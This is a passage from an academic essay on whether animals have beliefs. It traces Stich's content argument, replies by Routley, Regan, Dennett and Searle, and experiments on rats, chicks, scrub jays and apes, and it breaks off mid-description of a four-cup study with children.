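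In the same 1978 paper, Stich was impatient with the idea of beliefs that nobody can put into words. Gilbert Harman had suggested that stimulations of the retina are beliefs, though perhaps ones that we could never express, and Stich called this a retreat into "mysticism". A year later he took inexpressible beliefs seriously in the case of dogs. The two positions are compatible, because a dog's states seem to have the functional role of beliefs and retinal stimulations do not. But the 1978 paper shows how strongly he was drawn to the view that beliefs must have content.

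### Why Stich wanted psychology without content

Stich had two main arguments for keeping content out of scientific psychology. He gave one in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978). Suppose someone builds an exact physical replica of Stich. Both of them say that they have tasted a Château d'Yquem 1962. Stich's belief is true, but the replica has only just come into existence and has never tasted any wine, so its belief is false. The argument then runs:

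1. Properties that explain behaviour in psychology must be ones that a person shares with an exact replica.
2. If one belief is true and another is false, they are not the same belief.
3. So Stich and his replica have different beliefs, although psychology should explain what they say in the same way.
4. So believing that one has tasted the wine is not a property that scientific psychology should use.

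He found the first premise obvious, but critics replied that psychology can also use facts about a creature's history and surroundings.

The other argument came from the similarity theory. If reports of belief depend on our interests and on how much the believer resembles us, they are a poor way to classify the causes of behaviour. Marras, discussing the 1983 book, treats this as a subtler charge than the claim that the terms of common-sense psychology refer to nothing. Stich proposed that psychologists instead classify mental states by a kind of syntax. They would match each state with a formula, so that causal relations between the states mirrored formal relations between the formulas, and ignore what the formulas were about. Jerry Fodor had pointed out that such a description reveals little about meaning. A program simulating a chess game and one simulating the Six Day War of 1967 could,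 by coincidence, be identical once compiled, and the machine would go through the same steps in either case.

Egan (1989) argued against Stich that syntactic theories capture no generalisations that theories using content miss, and that they seem unable to explain many regularities in behaviour that content explains easily. Animals may provide an example. A dog, a jay and a person may all go back to where they last saw food, though their inner states are probably organised very differently. Saying that each believes food is there identifies something they have in common, which a theory based only on the form of their inner states might miss.

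### What he took back

In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, an essay written a little over a decade after the replica argument and later reprinted, Stich (2011) says that the "official" thesis of his 1983 book was only that serious scientific psychology should not use notions like belief and desire. That doesn't entail that beliefs don't exist, although people often read the book as an argument that they don't. The book did treat that as a live possibility.

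In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), Stich moved further away from both claims. His encyclopedia entry *Eliminative Materialism* sets out the usual argument against the existence of beliefs. According to this argument, beliefs are postulated by a common-sense theory, the theory is badly wrong, and so beliefs don't exist, any more than phlogiston does. By 1996 Stich thought that the conclusion doesn't follow, since people have been badly wrong about the stars, and stars exist. The conclusion would follow only with an account of when the words of a mistaken theory refer to nothing, and he argued that no available account could settle the matter. He also left open whether science could use content, writing that "the jury is still out."

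In *Replies to Critics*, Stich went further in answering a later paper by Egan, which argued that psychologists need content to explain how a computation amounts to, for example, seeing. Stich replied that this may not be content in the everyday sense. A scientist modelling Mrs. T's visual system would describe its states the same way before and after she lost her memory, whereas we would stop saying that she believed McKinley was assassinated. But he conceded that research on biases in judgment, and on how children come to understand minds, seems to use ordinary beliefs and desires and is flourishing. He had known little of this work in 1983, and had "rather naïvely" assumed that all scientific psychology would become computational. He now accepted that content has a role in scientific psychology, but warned that these fields might turn out to use a notion of content other than the everyday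 one.

His concession weakens the 1979 prediction that a scientific revision of the concept of belief would drop content early on. Stich acknowledged that it also leaves a puzzle. If we can use everyday reports to ascribe the same content to states in the heads of Einstein, a brain-damaged person and a dog, it is surprising that any science can use such reports. He found a possible answer in Peter Godfrey-Smith's work on scientific models, which can be useful even when scientists are vague about how closely the models resemble what they represent. Saying that a dog believes there is a bone by the fence might be useful in the same way.

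Stich also came to distrust the evidence for the similarity theory. He had relied on his own reactions to imaginary cases and those of a few colleagues and graduate students, but later studies suggested that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's. Dog owners might keep saying that Fido believes there is a squirrel up the tree even after a sceptic has asked about machines, and psychologists could test this by asking them.

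## Replies from Routley, Regan, Dennett and Searle, 1981 to 1996

Stich's own response to the dilemma was his similarity theory. Other philosophers meanwhile attacked the case against animal beliefs, or Davidson's arguments for the same conclusion, on various grounds. Most of them accepted that no English sentence expresses exactly what Fido believes about his bone, but disputed what follows from that.

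### Conditions that a believer need not meet

In *Alleged problems in attributing beliefs, and intentionality, to animals* (1981), the logician Richard Routley rejected arguments that a believer must use a language, be able to pretend, or be aware of error, as Davidson required. Human adults can do all these things, but that doesn't show that belief depends on them.

The same reply applies to the demand that a belief's content be specifiable. We can usually say what our neighbours believe because they resemble us, but the resemblance only makes their beliefs easier to describe and does not determine whether they have any.

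Routley also gave positive arguments, and the main ones did not rely on an analogy with people, as Stich's parity argument does. Some appealed to how animals' brains are organised, and others to the semantics of words like "believes". A semantic theory of belief need not mention the believer's language at all. On the best-known theory of this kind, which Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962:

> S believes that p if and only if p is true in every possible situation that fits how S takes things to be.

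Suppose Fido has seen his master bury a bone by the fence. In every situation that fits how Fido takes things to be, something by the fence looks and smells like a bone. Because Fido can't tell a real bone from a clever fake, it is real in some of these situations and fake in others. Strictly speaking, then, he doesn't believe that it is a bone, but he does believe whatever is true in all of these situations. We may have no convenient sentence for what he believes, but the theory doesn't require one.

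Stich could answer that a set of situations is no better than the list of triggers his imaginary psychologists compiled, since we can't learn from either how Fido thinks of the thing by the fence. Hintikka's theory is also too coarse for people. Cicero and Tully are the same man, so there is no possible situation in which one denounces Catiline and the other does not, and the theory can't separate Tom's belief that Cicero denounced Catiline from a belief that Tully did. Routley was one of the logicians who dealt with problems like this by adding impossible situations to the possible ones. That may work for Tom, who can tell us which names he accepts, but it is hard to see what a dog could do to show which impossible situations we should add for it.

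Routley concluded that attributions of belief to animals are "not impoverished or of reduced status". Armstrong had treated them as a looser way of talking, and Stich's young son thought animals have beliefs only "a little bit". Routley seems to be right about their status, though they are often less informative. If a stranger on a platform keeps looking at the clock, we may be sure she has a belief about when her train is due without knowing exactly what it is, and our not knowing doesn't make it any less a belief. In his doctoral dissertation, *Attributing Intentional States to Animals* (1989), Colin Allen examined arguments that animals present a *special* difficulty because nobody can specify the contents of their mental states, and found them poorly supported. He thought scientists who study animal behaviour should treat those states as real.

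### Frey, Regan and the interests of animals

In *Interests and Rights* (1980), R. G. Frey argued that because animals have no language, they have no interests. He was answering Peter Singer, who held that anyone judging an action by its consequences must count the interests of the animals it affects. Frey's argument was roughly this:

1. A creature has interests only if it has desires.
2. A creature has desires only if it has beliefs. A collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible, for example, believes that his collection lacks one.
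3. To believe something is to hold that a sentence is true.
4. A creature without language can't hold that a sentence is true.
5. So a creature without language has no interests.

On this view, a cat that believes the door is locked must take the sentence "The door is locked" to be true. Frey saw no reason to think that a cat or a human infant does this.

The third premise is hard to defend. A French speaker and a German speaker can both believe that snow is white even if they understand no sentence in common, so what they share can't be an attitude to a sentence. Tom Regan replied to Frey in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that children could hardly learn a language unless they already had some beliefs. To learn the word "ball", a child presumably has to believe that the adult is talking about the ball.

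These replies don't affect Stich's argument, which requires a content sentence in *our* language, not in the dog's. Regan answered Stich separately, arguing that having a concept is a matter of degree, whereas Stich had treated the concept of a bone as something Fido either has or lacks. People believe many things about bones, such as that they hold up the body, contain calcium and are good for dogs to chew. On Regan's view, the more of these beliefs a creature shares, the more fully it has our concept. Fido knows nothing about calcium or skeletons, but Regan held that he can believe that a bone will satisfy a certain desire of his. We also believe that bones satisfy this desire in dogs, so Fido shares at least one of our beliefs about bones and has our concept to some extent.

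Regan attacked two of Stich's premises. The first is that Fido has no concept of a bone because he is ignorant of anatomy. Regan replied that if concepts come in degrees, this ignorance doesn't mean Fido lacks the concept altogether. The second is that we have no sentence that gives the content of Fido's belief. Regan replied that we do have one if Fido can believe that something will satisfy his desire.

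However, if that sentence is read as an opaque report, it credits Fido with the concept of a desire, and a dog is even less likely to have thoughts about desires than about bones. Regan could replace it with "this is good to chew", which doesn't mention desires. But Fido may well believe the same of a slipper, so this belief alone can't give him any part of the concept of a *bone*. Regan would have to combine it with Fido's ability to pick out bones by their look and smell, which Stich had already granted.

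Fellows defends a stricter standard. Suppose that a piece of plastic on the lawn fools both Fellows and his dog. Fellows denies that they share a false belief, because his own belief makes sense only against a background of true ones. The dog bites the plastic, drops it and goes away. Fellows asks whether it now believes that the object was not made of calcium, and presumably it doesn't. Regan can reply that the dog went away because it stopped believing the object was good to chew, but he would then be conceding that the dog's belief was never quite the same as its owner's. Stich's own similarity theory, which also appeared in 1983, has much the same result.

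Regan's moral theory required animals to have beliefs. He argued that normal adult mammals are "subjects-of-a-life", meaning that they have beliefs, desires, memories and some sense of the future, and that their lives can go well or badly for them. In a preface to a later edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2011) maintained that human and animal welfare do not differ in kind, since in both cases the quality of a life depends on how far the individual's preferences are satisfied in harmony with one another. By then he also thought that there was abundant reason to count birds as subjects-of-a-life, and that fish might be subjects-of-a-life too.

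Fellows holds, on the contrary, that denying beliefs to animals has no moral implications. This is plausible for pain. A dog with a broken leg suffers whether or not it believes its leg is broken, and even Frey allowed that animals have painful sensations. But Fellows also says we can't credit a creature with desires unless we credit it with beliefs. If he is right, a dog without beliefs wants nothing, so nobody could wrong it by frustrating its desires. Many people think confining a healthy dog for life would be wrong partly because it would frustrate the dog's desires, so at least one common moral judgment depends on whether dogs have beliefs.

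### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought it a mistake to look for an exact content sentence in the first place. His view starts from how people make predictions. Someone who wants to know when an alarm clock will ring could in theory calculate it from the physics of the parts, but it is much easier to assume that the clock will do what its makers designed it to do. Someone playing against a chess computer usually can't use either method, because she doesn't know the program. She does better to ask what a good player would do in the computer's position. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this the intentional stance and describes it as a procedure:

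1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what would further its aims if its beliefs were true.

Dennett suggests a first rule for the second step: attribute to the creature a belief in every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Fido is interested in bones and has watched his master bury one, so by this rule he believes that the bone is where his master buried it. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He applies the strategy to mammals, birds, fish, spiders and even clams. On his account, a clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that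 the danger has passed.

In 1995 Dennett published a paper with the same title as Stich's, "Do Animals Have Beliefs?". Starzak and Newen list it with works by Stich and Davidson as arguing that animals have no beliefs because they have no language. That reading is hard to reconcile with what Dennett had written about clams.

Dennett thought that language misleads us about how precise beliefs are. It is difficult to imagine wanting something as specific as a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy without having words for it. But speakers often have to say something more specific than what they had in mind. His example is a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who replies, "Yes sir. How many?" We are so used to putting our beliefs into exact words that we come to think of a belief as a sentence stored in the head. Dennett regarded beliefs that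 resemble stored sentences as a special case and a poor model for other beliefs.

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett considers an argument about dogs that is very like Stich's. If a dog thinks, it must think some particular thought, perhaps that its dish is full of beef. But that differs from the thought that its plate is full of calves' liver, and from the thought that the red, tasty stuff in the thing it usually eats from is not the usual dry stuff. No English sentence gives exactly the dog's thought, so, on this argument, either the dog doesn't think or its thoughts are beyond our knowledge. Dennett rejects both conclusions. He says no sentence fits exactly because English makes distinctions that the dog doesn't make. But we could still find out how the dog tells things apart and how it uses these abilities, and we would then know as much about the content of its thoughts as we ever learn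 from conversation about another person's.

Dennett compares the content of a belief to the value of a goat. A goat may be worth fifty dollars today, but no fixed standard determines whether that is more or less than a goat was worth in ancient Athens. Goats still have value, and economists manage without such a standard. Similarly, "Fido thinks there is a bone by the fence" can be a good rough measure of what Fido believes even though there is no fact about which sentence measures it exactly.

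This challenges Stich's claim that we can't explain a creature's behavior by its beliefs unless we can say what those beliefs are. A rough content sentence is usually enough. Dennett also disagrees with Stich about what ideal research on Fido would achieve. Stich's psychologists only list the properties that trigger Fido's response, but Dennett would expect them also to learn what Fido does with the bone, what he compares it with and what he remembers about it. If they knew all this, it is hard to say what they would still be missing.

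In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), Dennett also recommends the stance to scientists who want to describe animal behaviour without committing to behaviourism or to a particular model of how animals process information. His example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A monkey that gives the call for a leopard may just be expressing alarm, or it may want the others to run up a tree, or want them to believe that there is a leopard. These descriptions lead to different predictions. For instance, a monkey that is just expressing alarm should call as readily when it is alone.

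### Stich's objections to Dennett

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) objected to Dennett's use of an ideal of rationality and to his view of what beliefs are.

People aren't ideally rational, and in everyday life we explain many of their actions by their mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat. But a perfectly rational agent never gets its sums wrong, so we couldn't give this explanation if we attributed only the beliefs that such an agent would have. Dennett sometimes allows that we should start from perfect rationality and then revise downwards. Stich preferred this version, but thought that we compare people with ourselves, not with a perfectly rational agent. We find the boy easy to understand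 because we make the same kind of mistake.

Evolution does not guarantee that animals are rational either. Stich imagines an animal that has plenty of different foods available, falls ill after eating one, and from then on takes everything similar to be poisonous. Most of its beliefs about these foods are false, but natural selection may favour it, since missing a few safe meals does it little harm and poison could kill it. Dennett's first rule is to attribute relevant truths, so anyone following it would expect the animal to eat food that it in fact avoids. To make better predictions, we would have to study how this species learns about food, which is the kind of work the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

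Stich also doubted that anyone knows what an animal *ought* to believe. When a fly passes a frog, ought the frog to believe that an insect is flying off to the right, only that there is food there, or perhaps only that if it flicks its tongue in a certain way, "something yummy" will end up in its mouth? Dennett has a good answer to this, because he never claimed that one of these sentences must be exactly right, and all three lead us to expect a flick of the tongue. Stich's harder case is a species of fly that gives frogs acute indigestion. A frog that believed this about the fly would presumably leave it alone, so the choice of content affects what we predict. Whether the frog ought to believe it may depend on its experience, and Stich asks how many other frogs it must have seen suffer after eating such flies. Dennett's rule doesn't specify a number, so we would have to watch what frogs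 actually do.

Stich's other main objection was to Dennett's instrumentalism. As Stich understood him, Dennett treats beliefs as useful fictions for predicting behaviour, which need not correspond to anything inside the believer. Dennett had imagined two robots that behave like a woman called Mary, one by running the same program as she does and the other by working in a quite different way. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. Stich replied with a case that Dennett had described, in which some "people" turn out to be organic puppets that Martians control from a distance. Dennett agreed that this discovery would upset our view of them as believers. Yet the puppets would be as easy to predict as before, so we must expect more of a believer than predictable behaviour.

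In 1979 Stich allowed that what Fido knows about the bone might be spread over many separate routines, and that if so, Fido would have no beliefs. On the instrumentalist view, Fido would still have beliefs as long as the intentional stance kept predicting what he did. Dennett describes his own position in less extreme terms in *True Believers*, where he says that belief is perfectly objective but that we can detect it only by using the intentional stance and seeing how well it works.

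If successful prediction is enough for belief, it is also hard to exclude thermostats. Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter condition. The same simple mechanism makes the thermostat turn off the boiler every time, and once we know about the mechanism we gain nothing by mentioning a belief. Bennett thought we should attribute beliefs only when they unify behaviour that has no single mechanical explanation of this kind. A dog that gets to its food by digging, taking a longer path or whining at the door is a much better candidate than a thermostat.

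Fellows uses the chess computer to argue that the success of the intentional stance doesn't show that dogs literally have beliefs. If we treat the computer's beliefs as a convenient fiction, we can treat Fido's the same way. Fellows anticipates the question of why our own beliefs aren't a fiction too. He answers that we have language, but this answer relies on Davidson's argument, whose two premises remain in doubt. Bennett's condition is a better way to separate the dog from simple machines, because it depends on how they produce their behaviour, not on whether they can talk.

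### Searle on translation

John Searle agreed with Dennett that dogs have beliefs, but for nearly opposite reasons. He began his 1994 article "Animal Minds" by claiming that many species have consciousness, thought processes and intentionality, by which he meant the mind's ability to be about things. He was convinced both because dogs behave as we do and because the bodies producing that behaviour are similar to ours, with eyes, ears, skin and a nervous system that work in much the same way.

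Searle replied to the argument from content that an imprecise translation doesn't show that there is nothing to translate. A translator who can't find an English sentence that means quite the same as a line of foreign poetry doesn't conclude that the line means nothing. Likewise, the lack of an exact English sentence for what Fido believes is no evidence that he believes nothing. Searle directed this mainly at Davidson, but it applies equally to anyone who infers from Stich's argument about bones that Fido has no beliefs.

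Searle's comparison is less effective against what Davidson and Stich concluded. Davidson denied that he was relying on this inference, and Stich himself had objected to it in 1979 on behalf of an imaginary defender of animal beliefs. Stich's final verdict rested on whether a state that we can't translate is an unusual belief or no belief at all. That is a question about the concept of belief, and Searle's comparison doesn't answer it.

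The comparison with translation also works only if there is an original to translate. A translator has the line of poetry in front of her and can ask its other readers whether her version comes close, but whether Fido has any belief to translate is the point in dispute. Searle therefore needs independent evidence that dogs have beliefs, and he offers an example. A dog barks up a tree because it believes the cat is there, then stops when it sees the cat running through the neighbour's yard. Searle says that the dog has corrected its belief, and that to do this it must be able to tell a situation in which the cat is up the tree from one in which it isn't. This is good evidence that the dog takes something to be so, though it doesn't show how the dog thinks of cats or trees.

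Searle and Dennett disagree about whether there is an exact fact about what an animal believes. Searle distinguishes the original intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of words and pictures. The sentence "Our mothers bore us", which Dennett borrows from Quine, could be about boredom or about birth, and only its writer can settle which. On Searle's view, thoughts don't get their meaning from anyone else in this way. Dennett replies that a shopping list in someone's memory gets its meaning just as a list on paper does, from the part it plays in what the person does, and that natural selection gave the brain the organisation that makes this possible. If Dennett is right, once we know everything about how a dog sorts things and uses what it learns, there is nothing more to know about what it believes. Searle's view leaves room for a further fact that no human sentence captures.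 It is hard to think of an experiment on dogs that would favour either view.

Routley, Dennett and Searle all deny that a belief must have a content that someone can state exactly in a sentence. Dennett adds that we could in principle describe the content completely in some other way. Only Regan tries to meet Stich's demand by supplying a sentence for the content of the dog's belief, and his sentence gives only part of what we mean when we say that Fido believes there is a bone in the yard.

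## Experiments on whether animals act from beliefs, 1981 to 2026

The parity argument relies on everyday observations, such as a dog pawing at the cupboard that holds its bone. Watching one such episode can't tell us whether the dog has a belief about the bone or only the separate routines that Stich allowed might explain its behavior. Jonathan Bennett argues in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that nobody can interpret one-off episodes, so we have to see how an animal responds to whole classes of input.

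Many of the experiments psychologists have run since about 1980 use the same method. The animal learns two things at different times, neither of which is enough on its own to determine what it should do, and the experimenters test whether it combines them.

### Rats and the food that made them ill

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike put cats in cages that they could open by a movement such as pressing a lever or pulling a string. The cats struggled until they hit on the right movement, and over many trials they found it faster. Thorndike concluded that a reward strengthens whatever the animal was doing just before it, but that the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) illustrates the theory with a chicken that crosses the road because it has crossed before and something satisfying followed each time. If rats press levers for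 the same kind of reason, they don't press because they believe that pressing brings food.

Edward Tolman thought that rats expect particular rewards. In one experiment from his laboratory, rats ran a maze nine times and found bran mash at the end. On the tenth run they found sunflower seeds, which they liked less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly, perhaps because they had been expecting mash. But a defender of Thorndike could say that the seeds were a poor reward and had simply weakened the habit of running.

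Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, avoided this problem by changing what the rats thought of the food while they were away from the lever. The experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food, which came whether they pressed or not.
2. The researchers gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food.
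3. The rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats, which had an aversion to the free food. They couldn't have learned this from the results of pressing, because pressing no longer produced food. A general loss of interest in food after illness doesn't explain the difference either, because a later test confirmed that the control rats' aversion was about as strong. Adams and Dickinson got the same result whether the rats met the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. The rats seem to have combined what they learned in the first stage (pressing brings this food) with what they learned in the second (this food is bad).

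Still, the lever might have reminded the rats of a food that now disgusted them, and they might have avoided it without any belief about what pressing does. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla made this explanation less likely in 1985. Their rats pressed a lever for one food, either sugar solution or pellets, and pulled a chain for the other. When the experimenters paired one food with a mild toxin, the rats did less of the action that had earned it and carried on with the other action. But the lever might still have reminded them of one food and the chain of the other. So in 1996 Anthony Dickinson and others gave rats a single pole, which they could push one way for one food and the opposite way for another. When the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Because they pushed the same pole for both foods, the rats must have connected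 each food with a movement.

Rats also notice when an action stops making a difference to whether they get food. In experiments Blaisdell describes, a rat earned one food with a lever and another with a chain. When one of the foods also began to arrive free, the rat did less of the action that earned it. This makes sense if the rat had believed it needed that action to get that food.

Whether rats think of pressing as *causing* the food is harder to establish. Blaisdell uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between a cause and a sign. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but someone who pushes the needle down should not expect rain. In 2006 he and his colleagues reported a test of whether rats make this distinction. The rats had learned that a light came before a tone, and also that the light came before food. Rats that only heard the tone went to look for food, as if the light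 must have come on. Rats that had just produced the tone themselves by pressing a new lever looked for food less. Dominic Dwyer and others replied in 2009 that a rat busy with a lever has less time to look for food, which might explain the difference without any reasoning about causes. The evidence that rats know what follows from their actions is much better than the evidence that they distinguish causes from signs.

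### When wanting lags behind

The rats' desires changed less readily than a person's might. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Immediately after a session with sugar, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much. In another experiment, rats cut down on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar again after being ill.

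So the rats had to taste the sugar and find that they no longer liked it before they would stop taking the first step towards it. A person who hears that the oysters were bad can lose the desire for oysters at once. In Stich's sketch, beliefs readily change what a creature wants, but this happens less readily in rats, at least for actions well before the reward. Balleine and colleagues think a more automatic process, tied to signals of food, influences the last step.

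Rats usually keep pressing to some extent even after the food has lost its value. Butterfill (2022) asks why in *Lecture 02*, since the change in the food shouldn't affect pressing at all if it is a habit, and should stop it if the rat presses in order to get the food. The usual answer is that two processes control the same action, one that represents the outcome and its value and another that works as Thorndike thought. Practice affects the balance between them. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, actions can turn into habits with long repetition. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* confirms that mice with limited training are still sensitive to value. They pressed a lever less after drinking their fill of the flavour it had earned them than after drinking their fill of another.

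Habits also govern much human behaviour. In a study that Butterfill cites, cinema-goers with a strong habit of eating popcorn ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. Nobody would infer that they had no beliefs about popcorn. An animal that fails a devaluation test may likewise have beliefs that weren't controlling what it did on that occasion, so passing the test is much more informative than failing it.

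### Chicks that chased their food away

The best-known failure comes from chicks. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry cockerel chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup that moved when they did. For 20 of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but only half as far, so the chick could catch it by walking further than usual. For the other 20, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so walking towards it drove it away, and the chick could reach it only by walking away until it caught up. For half of each group, the chick's whole visible surroundings moved as well as the cup.

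Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| Everything in view | 94% | 22% |

The chicks in the right-hand column mostly ran after the cup. When Hershberger switched the apparatus off on the last day, chicks from all four groups reached the stationary cup on at least 96% of trials, so they hadn't lost their appetite or their ability to walk.

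Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes concluded that a chick's approach to food is not based on a belief about what approaching will achieve. If the chick ran towards food because it believed this would get it the food, as we would naturally say, a hundred trials should have been enough to change its mind. Rats behaved similarly in a 1979 study that Blaisdell describes. A tone signalled food, and the rats approached the food tray during the tone even though doing so lost them the food for that trial.

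Hershberger's observations of individual chicks make his results harder to interpret. In the group for which only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks at some point reached it on four trials in a row from the furthest starting position, more than half a metre away. They did this by heading for a piece of glitter tape on the wall that marked where they and the cup would meet. They then got worse, apparently because seeing the cup come closer tempted them to turn round too soon. Some began to walk away from it, peck at the wall, and then suddenly turn and lunge at it. One chick in the group for which everything moved learned to sidestep along the runway without looking at the cup, and failed on only 6 of its last 60 trials.

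Hershberger's own explanation was that a chick chooses what to approach, and its legs then work automatically to make that thing appear larger. Because the runway reverses the usual effect of walking, this mechanism keeps the chick walking toward a cup that moves further away. He mentions similar runaway behaviour in fish, rodents and people. On this reading, the runway disrupts the mechanism that turns wanting into moving, which Stich's sketch left unexplained. A chick might still believe that there is food in the cup while it chases the cup down the runway.

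### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Heyes and Dickinson turned work of this kind into a general test. They held that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the two combine rationally to produce it. *GOALIATH*, a paper on theories of goal-directed behaviour, summarises the two conditions:

- The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its action relates to the outcome. Researchers can test this by changing the relation, for instance by making the action cancel the outcome.
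- The desire criterion requires evidence that the animal wants the outcome. Researchers can test this by making the outcome more or less attractive.

A rat's lever-pressing can meet both conditions. A chick's approach to food seems to fail the first, although it looks at least as purposeful. *GOALIATH* argues that even these criteria include some unnecessary theory. They are still far more definite than anything in Stich's paper, because they specify what should happen in a particular experiment if common sense is right about a particular action.

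Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected in 1995, and Heyes and Dickinson replied in the same issue with *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Allen and Bekoff's most general point was that we can't test one belief attribution by itself. If an animal doesn't do what we expect of a creature with a certain belief, we can still attribute the belief and revise another assumption, such as what the animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and gave an example in which a hasty researcher would go wrong. Rats that have learned to press for sugar solution while hungry change their behaviour when they are made thirsty instead, if they have had a chance to consume sugar solution and pellets while thirsty. A researcher who hadn't given them that chance might see no change in how fast they pressed and wrongly conclude that no desire was involved.

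But they insisted that there must be *some* conditions under which we would stop attributing beliefs. People find it natural to say that a sunflower wants the sun, and if nothing an organism does can count against such a claim, the evidence for it is weak too.

Allen and Bekoff also suggested that the chicks might have believed that running at the cup gets food, since it seemed to on roughly 30% of trials. Occasional success can sustain a belief despite many failures. Heyes and Dickinson answered with a record of a single pigeon. The pigeon had learned that food followed a small visual signal, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. After a while it stopped pecking, and the food came back. It then started pecking again and lost the food again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

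Getting food without pecking started the bird pecking again. If it had pecked because it believed pecking produced food, this should have made it less inclined to peck. The pattern is easy to explain if the signal attracts pecks whenever food regularly follows it, whatever effect the pecks have. This explanation seems good for the pigeon, but it works less well for Hershberger's chicks, several of which learned to walk away from the cup and later got worse for a different reason.

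A third disagreement was about where to test animals. Allen and Bekoff thought that Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to how animals live and evolved, and no chick in a farmyard meets food that moves away at twice the chick's own speed. Heyes and Dickinson replied that evolution will make even automatic reactions look sensible in natural conditions, so to find out whether the *individual* is being rational, we have to put it where its usual reactions no longer work.

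Both sides have a point. I would not read much into a chick's failure in so strange a place, but success there is impressive.

The criteria cover only beliefs about what an action will achieve. Fido's belief that the bone is in the next room is a different kind, and Allen and Bekoff thought that states like a bee's "cognitive map" might have content even if the bee fails the tests. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could know this unless the map guides behaviour that is rational given what it represents. That is a fair demand, but an animal can meet it without pressing levers. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) kept the basic distinction in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, separating representations of what is probable from representations of what is valuable. They call the first "belief-like" but do not adopt Stich's condition that nobody can specify their content.

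### Scrub jays and the age of a worm

Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later, so they need something like beliefs about where things are. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Dickinson studied what the jays remember. The birds stored peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and wax worms in the other, 120 hours apart, and could search the tray four hours after storing the second food. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but some of the birds had learned in earlier trials that worms are rotten after 124 hours.

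These jays looked for worms when the worms were four hours old and for peanuts when the worms were 124 hours old. To rule out smell, Clayton and Dickinson took all the food away before the test and put in fresh sand. A second group of jays, which had always found fresh worms because the experimenters replaced the old ones, preferred the worm side after both intervals. Since the second group still remembered where the worms were after 124 hours, the first group hadn't simply forgotten.

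The birds needed to keep track of what they had stored, where, and roughly how long ago. They could have judged a worm's age by how faint their memory of it was, without remembering when they stored it as a person might. That explanation changes what the jay believes about time, but the jay still remembers a worm in a particular place and so still has a belief about its location.

A later experiment by Clayton, Kara Yu and Dickinson (2003) is closer to what Stich had in mind. The jays already knew how long crickets usually stay fresh. After hiding some, but before they could go back for them, they learned that crickets were now spoiling at a different rate. When they were allowed to search, they reversed their usual preference. They had seen no change in the hidden crickets, and nobody had rewarded or punished them for searching in that place. They seem to have combined the new information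 about crickets in general with their memory of the particular crickets they had hidden.

In 1978 Stich had distinguished beliefs from other stored information by how readily they combine with one another. The jay's memory of its cache combined with something the jay learned only afterwards. The jay would have to use its memory of which places held crickets even if, as a sceptic might say, the spoiled crickets had just changed how much it liked crickets, much as illness changed how much the rats liked sugar. A fixed habit of returning to a particular place wouldn't let it use that memory.

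### The other cup

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus is supposed to have described a dog that follows a scent to where the road divides in three. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Ancient writers debated whether the dog had reasoned "this way, or that way, or the other; not this way; not that way; so the other".

Josep Call tested great apes on a simpler version in 2004. An experimenter hid food in one of two cups and shook only the empty one, which made no sound. Bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans tended to choose the other cup. Call ran control tests to check that the apes weren't just attracted to noisy cups or put off by silent ones.

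Even so, an ape might succeed without connecting the two cups. It could treat each as a place where there might be food, cross one off, and try what is left. It would never have represented that the food is in one *or* the other, so it wouldn't have inferred anything about the second cup. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey separated these possibilities in a 2016 study of children, using four cups:

1. The experimenter hides one reward in cup A or cup B, and another in cup C or cup D.
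2. The experimenter shows that B is empty.
3. The child picks one cup.

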